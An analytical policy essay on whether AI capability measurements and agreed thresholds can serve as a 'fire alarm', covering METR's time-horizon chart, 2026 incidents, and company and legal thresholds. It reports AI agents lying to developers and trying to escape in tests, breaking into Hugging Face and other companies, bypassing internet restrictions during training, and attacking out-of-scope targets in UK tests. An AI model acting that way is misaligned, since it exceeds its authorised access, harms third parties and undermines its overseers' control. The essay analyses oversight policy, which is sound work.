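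Some AI results are yes-or-no facts without anyone having to choose a cut-off. A model either completes AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network or it doesn't, and a security manager can understand that without a chart. Such a result is closer than a time horizon to the example of a lake that either freezes or doesn't. But AI's wins at chess and Go were also yes-or-no facts, and people explained each of them away by saying the game was easier than it had looked. People have less to argue about when a lake stops freezing, because they already know what the frozen lake was good for.

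Liu's participants also judged a harm that had already happened, in a study that took about two minutes. Liu and colleagues collected ratings and did not measure whether anyone would act differently. Seeing 80 winters at once is unlike living through them, and the paper leaves open whether people would get used to a lake that never freezes as they get used to warmer weather. People who follow AI see new records one release at a time, which is closer to the conditions in which Moore's Twitter users stopped commenting.

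## Has the task-length chart created shared urgency?

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, and within a year its chart had an audience far beyond forecasters. The response to it is a test of two opposite predictions. One is that concern about a danger builds without an alarm, as evidence accumulates and a few people speak early. The other is that people get used to each new sign and dismiss it.

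### Two predictions

Grace (2021) doubts that people need a fire alarm, partly because real ones often fail. In a filmed rerun of the 1968 smoke experiment that added a fire alarm, a person alone got up to investigate, while people sitting among indifferent actors stayed where they were. In another recording, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do. Grace also cites a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store, where all ten people who died were in the restaurant. Some diners had been unwilling to leave before finishing or paying for their meals, though she isn't sure this explains the deaths.

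She also questions Yudkowsky's account of how alarms get people to leave. If an alarm works by making it common knowledge that leaving isn't embarrassing, it has to do so almost every time, because anyone who knows that people sometimes ignore alarms can't be sure that the others in the room take this one as permission to go.

Grace thinks alarms may help more modestly, by giving cautious people evidence that doesn't depend on their own judgment. People who get up because they think they smell smoke may just look nervous, but if an alarm rang, they can defend the decision afterwards. She compares this to a hypochondriac who owns a good pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen. Other people are more likely to believe its readings because the patient didn't build it.

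METR's chart could work the same way. A person who worries about AI can point to a measurement by an outside organisation instead of a personal hunch. This can help even if the chart doesn't create common knowledge, because each person who speaks up makes it a little easier for the next.

Grace expects most dangers to go through what she calls "the normal dance of accumulating evidence and escalating discussion". People act less on a risk when others are watching, so concern grows more slowly than it should, but it still grows. In her example, small pieces of evidence, argument and a few people willing to look odd can change minds in a society that believes the world is flat, without one spectacular event. She points out that climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons all came to worry people without a single moment when worrying became acceptable.

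The smoke experiment gives some support to both this view and Yudkowsky's. When alone, 75% of students responded. If students in groups of three had acted independently, somebody would have responded in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³), but somebody did in only 38%. Being in a group therefore suppressed most of the response without eliminating it. It also delayed the response, since only one of the 24 students in those groups reported the smoke in the first four minutes.

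The main objection in readers' replies to Grace's essay came from a reader who agreed with her that most risks never get a fire alarm, but thought this was bad news. The reader argued that creating common knowledge takes money and effort, so it doesn't exist where nobody has made that investment. The reader saw very little evidence that people coordinate well ahead of a danger without common knowledge, and cited the COVID-19 pandemic, the Challenger space shuttle, the Chernobyl reactor and global warming as examples of failure.

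These cases show that concern can build and still come too late to prevent the harm, so whether Grace's optimism is justified depends on how much time there is. Concern about AI would have to keep up with a time horizon that METR thinks is doubling every 3.6 months.

Yudkowsky made the opposite prediction with Nate Soares in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they recall that in about 2010 people said the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. By August 2025 AIs had done both in tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe humanity's response as "a collective shrug". They expect people to treat slightly more determined escape attempts, and later more competent ones, as old news.

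One reason they give is that the first signs appear in contrived laboratory tests, and only some of the time. Another is that developers have an incentive to play down these signs, so experts never agree about what any one observation means. They also argue that danger doesn't grow in proportion to ability, since an AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet.

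Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a large shock would necessarily help either, because in their view shocks mainly help people who already have a plan. COVID-19 drew the world's attention to pandemics, yet governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to.

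### The chart's reception

People who follow AI closely have taken the chart seriously. Forecasters put it at the centre of their models, and AISI used METR's method in its own tests. *How to game the METR plot* criticises AI safety researchers for making huge changes to their timelines and research priorities because of it. Within six hours of the result for Claude Opus 4.5, two popular researchers had announced such changes, drawing more than 200 likes. The critic also suspects that the chart has influenced large investment decisions, but admits to having no first-hand knowledge of them.

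The result for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 drew general press coverage. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a Sky News report, describes days when the whole tech world seemed preoccupied with one graph. The reporter wrote that the new result had turned the mood "from feverish to panicked". One METR researcher posted a note he had sent to old college friends, telling them to expect something "many orders of magnitude more chaotic" than anything in their lifetimes. His colleague Joel Becker said he had stopped paying into a pension.

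These reactions fit Grace's comparison with the pulse oximeter. The measurement gave a researcher enough confidence to tell his friends something that might otherwise have sounded absurd. But a person can stop a pension, like changing a diet, without anyone else's agreement. The Sky News report also mentions markets moving in response to small changes in AI assessments, but it doesn't identify any particular trade, so there is still little evidence that investors act on METR's chart.

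But in the same report, Becker said METR was "increasingly nervous" about the measurements it was publishing, and the reporter wrote that progress could "just as easily be slowing down".

Thompson (2026) argued in March, in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, that a measure loses precision as it becomes a popular meme. MIT Technology Review had already called the task-length chart the "most misunderstood graph" in AI, and Thompson quotes METR's Sydney Von Arx telling that magazine that people were "reading too much into the graph". Thompson calls AI's technical progress incredible, and he expects AI to be more chaotic than sceptics believe and less important to the economy than its boosters predict.

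Claude Mythos Preview set off the next wave in May. Marcus described Twitter as overwhelmed with panic, which he called misplaced. Apart from his technical criticisms, he objected to how people extrapolated the trend. A baby that doubles its weight in four months does not keep doubling until it leaves for college, and he thought AI progress would also run into limits, such as shortages of energy and chips. He guessed that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of online jobs. He concluded that there is no need "(yet?)" to panic, leaving open that panic might be justified later.

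Attention to the chart grew from one record to the next, at least until May, which counts against the prediction that each new step "won't be news". But almost every alarming account came with a rebuttal, sometimes in the same article and sometimes from METR's own staff, which is the kind of disagreement Yudkowsky predicted. People who followed the chart knew that many others were following it too, but also that they disagreed about what it meant.

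There is less sign of growing concern outside the tech world. The AI 2027 team conceded that public attention to AI has not grown in the survey it tracks. A single survey can miss a change, and attention isn't the same as worry, but if public concern were steadily growing, at least some of it would probably show up there.

### Curves and incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's agents had also escaped from tests and hacked other companies. Within weeks, 51 House Democrats signed letters that asked the two companies to explain what had happened and called for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*).

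TechSpot's *Bernie Sanders tells OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta to pause AI development* (2026) reports that Sanders threatened action in the Senate, citing almost daily new stories about the companies. The effect lasted at least into the autumn. On 1 October, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley wanted AI developers to face the same kind of liability as makers of faulty products.

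Warnings from people inside the industry also moved Congress. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described the alarm on 11 September after Anthropic insiders warned that AI could end humanity. Four days later, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill.

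This is the best evidence for Grace's view that people who speak early make it easier for others to act. It also fits what Yudkowsky and Soares say about preparation, since the two senators already had a bill. But the warnings came two months after the Hugging Face break-in, so we can't tell how Congress would have received them without it.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He wrote that one of the two things that had convinced him was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer.

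The Indian Express presents Amodei's call as a response to the hacking incidents, but White (2026), writing to a British parliamentary committee as Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, said he made it because progress in the industry was accelerating. The first reason Amodei gave supports White's account. METR's public chart was probably not his main evidence of the acceleration, because METR had published no robust measurement of a new record since the spring, while Amodei could see Anthropic's unreleased models.

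The companies' pauses are more clearly linked to incidents. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests of its models and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

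OpenAI stopped more work in September, and two press accounts attribute the pause to something agents did. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) traces it to an agent that got around restrictions on its internet access during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

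Later that month, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord. Under the accord, companies would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026).

On 30 November Amodei announced Anthropic's latest delay, which put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that the delay was not a response to any incident, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. On the same day, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told British MPs that he was setting up a Cabinet committee on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives the speed of AI progress as his main concern and also mentions a recent cyberattack on the Department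 for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's benefits system.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Trend or incident? |
|---|---|---|
| August | 51 House Democrats ask OpenAI and Anthropic for explanations and call for hearings | Incident: the agents' break-ins |
| August | Sanders tells three companies to pause development | Incidents: almost daily news stories |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training | Incident: the attack on Hugging Face |
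| 31 August | Anthropic reports pausing outside cyber tests and some training | Incident, judging by the timing |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace | Trend, as the first of two reasons; some press accounts cite the incidents |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training and other work on its most capable models | Incident: agents' unauthorised actions online |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Neither, in its reported terms |
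| 30 November | Anthropic delays training its next model | Trend: part of slowing the frontier, with no incident behind it |
| 30 November | Burnham announces a Cabinet committee | Both: the pace of progress and the cyberattack |

Incidents prompted most of the actions, including all those in August. One reason may be that an incident makes the next step clear. A break-in has a victim and somebody responsible, so politicians can demand an explanation and the company can stop the activity that went wrong. A faster trend gives them no such target. The people in the table who acted on a trend either ran an AI company or had just spoken to people who did.

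Press coverage of the public chart was most alarmed between February and May, while the letters and pauses came after the July break-in. This suggests that the incidents mattered more than the chart. But agents could break into Hugging Face only because their abilities had risen, and years of worrying measurements may have made people more ready to take the break-in seriously.

Amodei's call came closer than any chart to serving the third function of an alarm, coordination. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Once rival companies had publicly agreed that slowing down was sensible, no executive needed to fear looking foolish for proposing it.

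The changes that followed were modest. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, says that Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing frontier models and said they planned to slow this work, not stop it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In November, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, then changed the 50 to 85. He assumes for argument's sake that AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level once it starts improving itself, so six 14-day waits would add only 84 days.

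Competition probably explains better than embarrassment why companies that have openly agreed on the danger still do so little about it. Embarrassment can explain why people stay silent, but these companies have already spoken. A company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, even if nobody ridicules it.

### Responses to METR's study of Anthropic

METR's 5 November report, which found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, drew a more official response than any point on the task-length chart. It is also a fairer test of whether a trend can prompt institutions to act, because it reported a measured trend and not an incident.

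Anthropic largely accepted the findings. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis and new safety and security steps within weeks. He also said Anthropic had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, so the study was not a reaction to the summer's incidents.

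On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-driven research. The models may therefore have passed a warning level that the company itself had chosen without anyone announcing it.

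The study surprised many forecasters, but thezvi points out that people inside the AI companies had been saying the same thing loudly for some time. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold in its document on Claude Opus 5.5, not far below METR's 1.9-fold.

The difference in reception probably owes a good deal to who was speaking. A company's excitement about its own products is easy to discount, especially when it is preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. Because of the redactions, forecasters were largely trusting METR's judgment. As Grace's comparison would suggest, they took the measurement seriously because someone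 other than the company had designed the test.

Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons business and trade committee, asked Anthropic on 27 November for the complete report. White replied on 4 December that the findings were serious and that Anthropic broadly agreed with them. She declined to share the redacted material, citing the same commercial and safety reasons McCandlish had given for redacting it. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He added that her reasoning strengthened concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

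This exchange is the clearest case of an official acting on a trend, since his letters are about METR's report and not an incident. He asked for information but did not ask Anthropic to slow down.

Burnham went further before MPs on 30 November, when he read aloud from a letter in which AISI had briefed him. In passages quoted by LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, AISI wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence of this accelerating. AISI was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, citing Politico, reports that AISI also warned in the letter that signs of AI improving itself may appear only once the process has begun.

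Little of this was new to specialists, but the way Burnham delivered it mattered. People see METR's chart one at a time, on different days and with different commentary. Burnham spoke to the chairs of the Commons committees together, and the government published the letter the same day, so every chair knew the others had heard it. In this respect his reading resembled the cook's announcement at the picnic, which changed what the diners did although each already knew the fact. He also proposed an international agreement on four principles during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, and said that waiting for the leaders' summit that November would be too late.

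The task-length trend was not the only source of urgency. The cyberattack had happened only days before, and Burnham said its speed and nature pointed to the use of AI tools. He also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That is also a trend, and it may be easier to grasp than a time horizon because it counts attacks on real victims.

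The American response was weaker. thezvi endorsed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Democrats will have the power to do so in both chambers from 3 January 2027, according to Hendrix and Jackson (2026). Their *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* lists the technology investigations that lawmakers have proposed. Three weeks after the report, the newest entries, from 25 November to 1 December, concerned Google's dealings with schools, Nvidia's chip exports and the Department of Homeland Security's technology purchases, though lawmakers may yet take up METR's findings.

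Anthropic went public in November, weeks after METR's report. Its shares rose 5% on the day Amodei announced the six-week training delay and set out his proposals for a law, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*. One day's trading after an unsettled first week proves little, but it doesn't suggest that the delay frightened shareholders.

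## Can agreed thresholds turn a curve into an alarm?

Incidents prompted most of what companies and politicians did about AI in 2026, partly because a break-in makes the next step obvious. A new point on a trend line makes the next step obvious only if people have already agreed what to do when the trend reaches that level. They might agree that once METR estimates that a model can complete 40-hour tasks half the time, every frontier company will stop using its newest models to build better ones until outside testers have examined them.

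Such an agreement specifies a measure (METR's 50% time horizon), a value (40 hours), a measurer (METR) and a consequence (the halt and the examination). If it leaves any of these open, people will argue about it once the threshold is crossed, when companies have the most to lose.

### How a threshold does an alarm's work

The measurement provides the evidence, and anyone can use the trend to estimate when it will reach 40 hours and prepare for it. The agreement lets companies coordinate. An executive who halts research at 40 hours is keeping a promise, so she doesn't have to convince anyone that she isn't panicking. If METR publicly announces that the threshold has been crossed, every company knows that its rivals have heard and what they have promised to do. The announcement also turns a gradual rise into a yes-or-no fact, which people tend to find more striking.

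A threshold meets one of Yudkowsky's two demands, because it is tied to an action, halting research, that is drastic enough for people to put off until an alarm. It is harder to meet his other demand, to say how much time is left, because nobody knows how far a 40-hour horizon is from AGI. A threshold can more plausibly mark the point at which AI needs a particular safeguard, such as protection against theft.

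Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends company rules of this kind, which he calls if-then commitments. He concedes that many are vague and poorly justified. But a mature science of AI risk could take decades, so he wants companies to release their rules early and improve them as problems appear, as they do with new products. He suggests that critics pay less attention to missing rigour and more to how often companies revise their rules and whether they resolve the open questions.

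Revising the rules is a sensible way for companies to learn, but it makes it harder for them to coordinate. A company is more likely to stop at a threshold if it expects its rivals to stop there too, and it can't expect that if they may rewrite their rules first.

### A 40-hour threshold and a 16-hour reading

Whether a threshold triggers the halt can depend on how the rule is worded. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Under a 40-hour threshold, that result would start the halt immediately if the rule used the upper end of the interval, but not if it used the central estimate.

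The table assumes that the central estimate is 16 hours, that horizons double every four months, and that later intervals have the same proportional width.

| Figure the rule uses | Central estimate when the halt begins | Timing compared with the 16-hour reading |
|---|---|---|
| Upper end of the interval | 11.6 hours | About two months earlier |
| Central estimate | 40 hours | About five months later |
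| Lower end of the interval | 75 hours | About nine months later |

The choice moves the halt by almost 11 months. A rule based on the upper end of the interval would have triggered in February, when the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extended to 66 hours.

The upper-end rule is more likely to raise a false alarm. If the interval is treated as a probability distribution around 16 hours, the chance that Mythos Preview could already handle 40-hour tasks was about 7%. At those odds, halting makes sense only if missing a real crossing would be at least 13 times as bad as halting unnecessarily. That may well be true of stolen models or runaway research, but a company that doubts those dangers will reject the rule. One way to limit the disagreement is to tie less disruptive actions, such as extra testing, to the upper end and more disruptive ones to the central estimate.

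The central estimate gives more reliable alarms but less time to respond. Going from 16 hours to 40 takes 1.3 doublings, or 5.3 months. METR's study of Anthropic took 12 weeks from its start to publication, and Anthropic has allowed itself at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend) before it trains its next model. Together these take just over four months, which leaves about five weeks. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, less than three weeks would remain. If the company had already been using the model internally for three months, no time would be left.

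A threshold should therefore sit below the level at which the safeguards have to be ready:

trigger = T / 2^(L/d),

where T is that level, L is the time needed to test and respond, and d is the doubling time. With T at 40 hours and both L and d at four months, the trigger should be 20 hours. If the doubling time falls to two months, it should be 10 hours. Progress in AI research could shorten the doubling time just when companies most need the margin, so a fixed trigger becomes less safe as progress speeds up.

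A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a margin of this kind. The company could release a model under its ordinary protections only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. If a model had passed a threshold, Anthropic had to put the stronger protections in place before release.

The measure also has to be reliable at the chosen threshold. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so people would almost certainly dispute whether a model had crossed a 40-hour threshold. Depending on how cheating is counted, a model like GPT-5.6 Sol could also fall far below the threshold or far above it. An agreement could settle such disputes in advance by treating a model as over the threshold whenever the measurer can't show that it is under.

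### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra. The company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sorts dangerous abilities into levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), that model was the first launch OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, as a precaution. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, about seven months after its first High launch, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level in *Path to Astra*.

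OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. It limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026), and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

The threshold changed what OpenAI did. The company acted on a suspicion in August, more than three weeks before it was ready to declare a crossing, which is how a rule based on the upper end of an interval should work. But OpenAI restricted only some of the model's uses, and someone who hears that a model has reached "Critical" might expect the company to hold it back. The public needs to know the rule, not just the level's name, to know what will follow.

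OpenAI also measured its own model and judged its own safeguards. AISI published test results on 28 September, after the release had begun. For the tests, AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the programs that screen out dangerous requests. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment through software they relied on, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The results show how much depends on the classifiers, though not that the released version would behave this way. An outside test before release would have given that warning earlier.

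### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which is the closest any company has come to tying an action to the kind of trend METR measures. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. It can have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it can "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before.

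The doubling must meet other conditions. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, explains a substantial part of the gain. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Each condition requires a judgement, so two people with the same data could disagree about whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

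A rule based on METR's central estimate of 1.9 times would not trigger, but one based on the upper end of its interval, 2.8, would. In a comment quoted by thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, judged from the study and Anthropic's policy that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed". Anthropic's position changed within weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report: the main early signs point to an acceleration of less than a factor of two |
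| 26 October | Anthropic's stock-market filing: the company may not notice a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
| 2 November | First amended filing: this has already happened to Anthropic in the past, and it may "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's study: an acceleration of about 1.9 times; Cotra reads the threshold as crossed |
| 9 November | Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos 5.2: this model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
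| 10 November | Second amended filing: Anthropic has met the threshold |

Anthropic said it based its decision on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones. This is why the last two rows can both be true. The company had already warned of an imminent crossing three days before METR published its report, so the report was probably not what first prompted it to act.

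Letting expected acceleration count makes the threshold more useful as an alarm, because by the time test scores show faster progress, the research that produced the tested models is over. But it also makes the decision harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish.

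Even the measured part was a close call. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the figures in Anthropic's private August report, while the public report gave it as less than two. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the mid-July models had not crossed the threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so whether the models had crossed the threshold depended on who had the right to round the figure.

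Anthropic announced the crossing in a filing for investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The press did notice. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, cites a source headlined "Anthropic says a key AI safety alarm has been triggered". One advantage of a filing over a blog post is that a company faces legal penalties for false statements in it. But few people outside finance read filings, so this one did little to create common knowledge.

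### What followed the crossing

Under its policy, Anthropic plans several measures for this stage, but none of them is a halt. It plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats, including threats from its own staff and from AI systems, which it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of whether its models behave as intended, and tests that are better than outside bug hunters at finding ways around its safeguards.

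In the 80,000 Hours podcast transcript *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez), the host describes the threshold as the point by which Anthropic planned to have taken its main steps against theft and to be monitoring all its AI development. According to FutureSearch, the company's target date for comprehensive monitoring is 1 January 2027, over seven weeks after it declared the threshold met, and a framework on the pace of development is due two weeks later. These dates are targets, not binding commitments. Anthropic therefore crossed the threshold before at least one of the safeguards that should have been ready for it.

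Some measures were under way by the end of November. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on Amodei's essay of 30 November, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also begun requiring staff to train and run its most sensitive models only on tightly restricted computers.

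The threshold did not cause the six-week training delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its 26 October filing, before it declared a crossing. Concern about the same acceleration may have led Anthropic both to delay training and to declare the crossing. Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can see when training begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. According to Mynavi News, the company will delay training further if it judges in January that the improvements are insufficient.

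### Companies that can rewrite their own rules

If Anthropic had crossed the threshold a year earlier, its policy might have required more. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old policy as a "binary trigger" under which Anthropic would stop training at a certain level of ability unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. One executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Less than nine months later, Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold. The old policy was worded differently, so we can't be sure the pledge would have applied, but it was meant for this kind of situation.

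Anthropic had changed its rules before. Its AI Safety Levels require stronger protections for more dangerous models, and in 2023 it promised to define the fourth level by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, because tests suggested that the model might help novices make biological weapons. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic had not kept its promise by then. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and Anthropic later added that its policy did set ability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered tests for warning signs, which the newer policy lacked.

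The research threshold has moved too. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported that in spring 2025 Anthropic planned new security protections if a model could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company or speed up AI development too much. The current definition, as Zinner gives it, requires a model that could replace the whole research staff, not just a beginner. A model would probably replace a beginner first, so the newer test would trigger later.

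The case for such changes is that Anthropic never claimed its rules were permanent. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity, notes that the company always had the right to revise them and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers made none. On this view, people were wrong to read the rules as binding promises. Karnofsky also favoured version 3.0. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, he thinks the earlier specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals.

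The essay credits Anthropic for openly admitting that it would not keep its promises. But it argues that people had relied on those promises, and that breaking them made it harder for companies and governments to trust and coordinate with one another. This is the more serious objection for anyone who wants a threshold to work as an alarm. A rule that a company can revise can still guide that company, but it gives rivals no reason to stop, because they can't count on the rule still being in force when the threshold is crossed.

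A company could keep some freedom to revise its thresholds as it learns by announcing every change well before it takes effect. If horizons double every four months and the company has promised six months' notice, it could relax a 40-hour threshold before its best model passed it only by making the case while that model's horizon was about 14 hours or less, when the company had less to gain from relaxing the rule.

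In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects companies to follow the spirit of their thresholds more than the letter. He expects a company to move a threshold or find a way to ignore it if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as though a model had crossed it if the model is plainly dangerous but still below it. He would still prefer companies to honour a threshold even when they think a crossing shouldn't count. If a company stops only when it agrees with the alarm, it is relying on its own judgement and the threshold adds little.

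That judgement matters more when tests are saturated. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog rud.is, says that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research no longer distinguish between its models, and that the company is now less confident in rating the risk as low. Anthropic's report also disclosed a gap in its classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months. A threshold that requires a safeguard therefore also needs someone to check that the safeguard is working.

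### Thresholds of computing power in law

A law can prevent companies from rewriting the rule and can bind their competitors too. Under its AI Act of 2024, the European Union presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk, meaning risk that could affect society as a whole, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

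Compute has practical advantages over test scores. A company knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, so it can give notice before the model exists. The amount is also hard to dispute by much, and a regulator can check it against the company's chips. The EU rule handles false alarms by letting a company argue that its model is not dangerous despite the compute. The burden of proof is on the company, whereas under a voluntary threshold outsiders usually have to prove that a model is dangerous.

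But crossing 10²⁵ operations is no longer notable. Grok 4's training run, the largest known, used about 50 times as much. The 100,000 H100 chips from the earlier example could perform 10²⁵ operations in about three days at 40% utilisation, and Colossus 2 could do it in about five hours. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a fixed threshold that once covered only a few exceptional models soon covers many ordinary ones.

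A compute threshold can be too high as well as too low. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach any given ability, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold. GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4.5 despite using less training compute. The EU lets the Commission update the threshold and add models on other grounds, which helps if officials act quickly. A compute threshold therefore works better for deciding which companies must report and test than for signalling that something dangerous has just happened. The required tests could supply the results needed for a threshold based on ability.

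### Getting competitors to stop

Companies could agree on capability thresholds without a law by each promising to stop if the others do. Each company might prefer a joint halt to a race but fear halting alone most of all. A conditional promise protects it from halting alone, but also lets every company keep going by pointing to one that hasn't stopped. In June, Anthropic pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches calls "a pledge that never has to be kept".

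Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October filing in the same way. Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. He adds that the company plans to have AI improve AI and expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. In November Anthropic nevertheless acted alone, with its training delay and its 14-day waits. These small sacrifices suggest that a company will take modest steps without its rivals, but that larger sacrifices need a rule that applies to everyone.

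Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that safety depends partly on whether developers are willing "or required" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Mynavi News lists the five principles he wants in law. Frontier developers would assess a new model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, and again before release. Government or approved outside bodies would test and audit the models, and independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait. Models above certain capability levels would have to meet matching safety standards, and a regulator could block the training or use of those that did not.

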